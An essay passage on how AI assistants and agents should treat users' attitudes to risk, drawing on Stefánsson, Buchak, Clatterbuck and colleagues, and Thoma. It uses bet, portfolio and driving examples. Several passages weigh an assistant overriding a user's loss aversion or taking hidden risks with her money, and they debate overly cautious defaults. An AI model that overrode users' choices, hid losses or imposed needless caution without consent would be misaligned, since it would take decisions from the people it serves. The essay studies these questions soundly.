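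In *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse*, Stefánsson (2020) predicts that a risk-averse person offered a series of bets will refuse each one, even if she thinks about the whole series. He compares her successive selves to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where none can choose for the others. He considers her refusals unfortunate but not irrational, and points out that it would be rational for her to pay to turn the series into a single choice or to remove her later option to refuse.

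An assistant could offer that service. If she authorises it in advance to take every bet of this kind, it can carry out her preference for the package without needing to correct her dislike of a single bet. If she changes her mind halfway, letting her withdraw could restart the backward reasoning, but forcing her to continue would put an old preference above her current one. Thoma notes that this reasoning can fail to start when nobody knows which bet will be the last, and that this is the more realistic case. A sophisticated person may then accept the bets without a binding arrangement.

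### Is there an unbiased person inside?

Correcting someone's choices assumes that the person has true preferences which those choices fail to reflect. Horter and colleagues, for example, assume that cognitive bias can hide annotators' true preferences. The economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden deny that such preferences must exist. They criticise the model of a person as a perfectly rational inner agent inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices. They argue that nobody has explained how this inner agent would form its preferences, or why good reasoning would always produce preferences that do not depend on context.

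By their argument, even someone who does the arithmetic of the coin bet perfectly cannot work out from it how much to mind losing 100 dollars. Someone could understand the odds completely and still refuse one bet but accept a hundred of them. If an assistant removes that person's loss aversion, the "true" preference it acts on comes from its designer's theory of rationality.

The critique still allows that people make ordinary mistakes. If she believes that a hundred bets are likely to lose money, she is wrong by her own standards, and we can say so without a theory of an inner agent. It is much harder to justify a correction that she would still reject after learning all the relevant facts.

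Loss aversion can also be defended by appeal to how losses feel. By his own account, the colleague refused because the loss would hurt more than the gain would please him. Stefánsson also gives this difference in feeling as an example of what could make the refusal rational. If welfare includes those feelings, λ describes part of the result itself.

The way an assistant reports results can affect how a loss-averse person experiences them. Suppose she wins $200 on each of 50 bets and loses $100 on each of another 50, and a loss hurts her 2.25 times as much as an equal gain pleases her. If she hears about each result separately, the gains count for 10,000 and the losses for 11,250, so the experience has a value of −1,250 even though she is $5,000 richer. If she sees only the final balance, she experiences a gain of 5,000. An assistant could therefore offer to report less often, although hiding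 losses from her without permission would be deceptive.

An assistant can't tell from her refusals whether losses really hurt her that much or whether she only overreacts to them, so it also needs evidence about her experience to use this argument.

### Acting as a representative or a tool

People already let others take risks for them, and how much those others should defer to them depends on the job. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report funded by OpenAI, applies this idea to AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision. It distinguishes proxy agents, which represent a user and should copy her attitude to risk, from off-the-shelf tools, which should produce good results and can use a risk attitude that their developer has chosen.

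In their example, Nate and Kate both like one restaurant more than twice as much as another, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table there. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books the worse restaurant because it is certain to have room. An assistant that took the chance on Kate's behalf would misrepresent her, even if its choice had the higher expected utility.

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish an instrumental view of risk attitudes, which they associate with tools, from an intrinsic view, which they associate with proxy agents. The difference matters most when a risk pays off. Suppose a financial adviser secretly makes an extremely risky bet with a cautious client's retirement savings and wins slightly more than a safe investment would have earned. On the instrumental view, the client's caution is only a strategy for getting money, so she has lost nothing, but on the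 intrinsic view she also cares about not taking such risks, so the adviser has deprived her of something despite the profit.

Buchak's theory complicates that pairing. She treats a risk attitude as instrumental, but also as a legitimate choice about how to pursue one's goals. So even if the client doesn't value caution for its own sake, she could object to having someone else's strategy imposed on her.

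A developer can avoid inferring a user's exact attitude to risk by letting users compare the track records of several options and choose for themselves. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of three model portfolios from Schwab. In hypothetical results for 1970 to 2014, the conservative one returned 8.1% a year with a maximum loss of 14%, while the aggressive one returned 10% a year with a maximum loss of 44.4%. For a travel assistant, Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest publishing the share of flights missed and the average time spent in airports.

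Framing can still influence a person's choice from a menu. The Schwab table also shows $10,000 growing to about $390,000 in the conservative portfolio and $892,000 in the aggressive one. An investor who focuses on those totals may choose differently from one who focuses on the maximum loss, even though both sets of figures are accurate.

### When the attitude is unknown or other people bear the risk

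A developer still has to choose a default for users who have expressed no preference. Buchak's Risk Principle is to choose for a person using the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk unless we know that they have a different one. She compares the problem to driving a carpool with broken seatbelts. The driver needs everyone's permission to set off with the belts broken, but not to fix them first and arrive late.

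Clatterbuck and colleagues object that excessive caution can also harm people. A client whose adviser avoids every risk may miss out on a better retirement, and treating that as less important than losing existing savings already assumes risk aversion. In the coin example, a cautious default costs her an average of 50 dollars per refused bet. That is a small amount for one bet while the assistant finds out what she wants, but it adds up to an average of 5,000 dollars over a hundred bets.

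An assisting AI has less reason to respect a person's attitude to risk when somebody else could get hurt. Clatterbuck and colleagues accept reasonable differences between cautious and bold drivers, but think an autonomous car should not copy a user who likes to drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit. They also suggest guardrails for financial agents, such as excluding one that puts all its client's money into lottery tickets. The case for the financial restriction is weaker because it is paternalistic. It protects the client from herself, which requires a judgment about what is good for her, whereas protecting pedestrians from a reckless user requires no such judgment about the user.

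Another conflict arises when many agents face the same kind of choice. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), Thoma asks whether an artificial agent should act for its user or for those who control many such agents, like designers and regulators. Suppose an automated rescue centre can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Thoma thinks that many human coordinators would reasonably save the one. But a designer who sets the policy for a hundred independent cases can save 100 people for certain, or 150 on average by gambling each time.

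Compared with the safe choice, each gamble saves two more people or one fewer, so the arithmetic is the same as for Samuelson's bet. The chance that the risky policy would save fewer than 100 people is less than 1 in 2,000. Thoma concludes that the designer should be risk neutral in each case, even though a person facing only one case need not be.

Her driving example involves smaller probabilities. Staying in lane has a 0.3% chance of killing one person, and changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of killing two. A driver might stay in lane to rule out killing two people. But over 100,000 of these situations, staying in lane would kill an average of 300 people, and changing lanes would kill 200. If self-driving cars copied the cautious driver, many more people would almost certainly die than if they changed lanes.

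These examples do not justify the same policy for private bets. If a provider accepts one coin bet for each of a hundred clients, the group almost certainly gains money, but each client still has a 50% chance of losing 100 dollars of her own money. Thoma similarly argues that, for users in general, a designer's policy changes the choice an agent makes but not the risks its user faces.

Pooling the results would change those risks. Samuelson observed that insurance companies reduce each owner's risk by dividing it among more people, and said his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of one hundredth the size. If the hundred clients shared their winnings and losses equally, each would gain 50 dollars on average and would lose money less than one time in 2,000. Even a client with a λ of 2.25 would want to join. Without pooling, a provider that ignores her attitude raises its clients'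 average winnings but leaves her with a gamble she didn't want.

Thoma finds that following users' attitudes to risk can produce worse total outcomes, while ignoring them lets companies or governments control decisions that used to belong to individuals. It can also seem unfair to hold a user responsible for a risk that makes sense only as part of a policy for thousands of people. The lives saved are a strong argument for the designer's perspective when strangers could be harmed, but the argument for letting a client decide is stronger when her own savings are at risk.

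### Explaining, asking and correcting beliefs

Much of the disagreement matters less if the person endorses a policy after seeing its consequences. The assistant could show her the possible results of one coin bet and of a hundred, then ask whether she wants it to accept such bets in future. If she agrees, it can accept them with her permission, without deciding whether loss aversion is rational. If she understands both sets of results and still refuses, it has a much better reason to respect her refusal.

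The explanation has to include the losses she could face along the way. In a long series of these bets, she has about a 9% chance of being down at least 500 dollars at some point. If that is all the money she can spare, she may have to stop before the gains arrive. The attractive figures for a hundred bets also assume that the bets are independent and that she will actually be offered all hundred.

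An assistant can steer a person by how it explains a bet. Refusing looks sensible on a chart of one bet, while accepting looks obvious on a chart of a hundred. If her answer changes with the chart, she may not have a settled attitude, as Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden would expect. Showing both charts together at least keeps the assistant from determining her answer through its choice of chart.

Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that an agent should check with its user after a particularly bad result, perhaps telling her that the result had a 20% chance of happening and asking whether she still wants such decisions. This gives her more information than a request to rate the outcome. But if the agent asks only after losses, when she is most upset by them, her answers could make it too cautious. Asking at fixed times, or after gains as well, would reflect her attitude to risk more fairly.

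Correcting only mistaken beliefs is the least intrusive form of correction. Suppose the person thinks the coin is fair, but it lands heads 60% of the time. Once the assistant tells her, the bet has a value of 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 225 = 30, so she accepts it with the same λ. Similarly, an adviser can tell an overconfident investor how volatile stocks have been and leave her to decide how much volatility she can stand.

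Probability weighting is harder to classify, because a person who gives an 80% chance a weight of 0.61 acts like someone who misjudges the odds. The assistant can ask her what she thinks the chance is. If she says 80% and still prefers a sure amount to the gamble, she has no false belief to correct. She may find the gamble hard to evaluate, as Oprea's account of prospect theory suggests. If so, presenting it more clearly could change her choice without any argument about her values.

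Sometimes the assistant has to act before she can answer. For a single coin bet, wrongly refusing costs her 50 dollars on average if her loss aversion is a mistake, while wrongly accepting costs her the equivalent of 12.5 dollars if it is a genuine preference. An assistant that compared only these costs would accept whenever it thought the chance of a mistake was above 20%. If her λ were 4, wrongly accepting would cost her the equivalent of 100 dollars, and the threshold would rise to 67%.

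That comparison favours intervention partly because it gives no weight to her authority over her own money. It also assumes that the two costs can be measured on one scale. People who disagree about whether loss aversion is a mistake may not accept that assumption. For one small bet, refusing costs little and leaves the decision to her. When the same offer is repeated, the cost of refusing adds up, but the assistant also has time to ask her.
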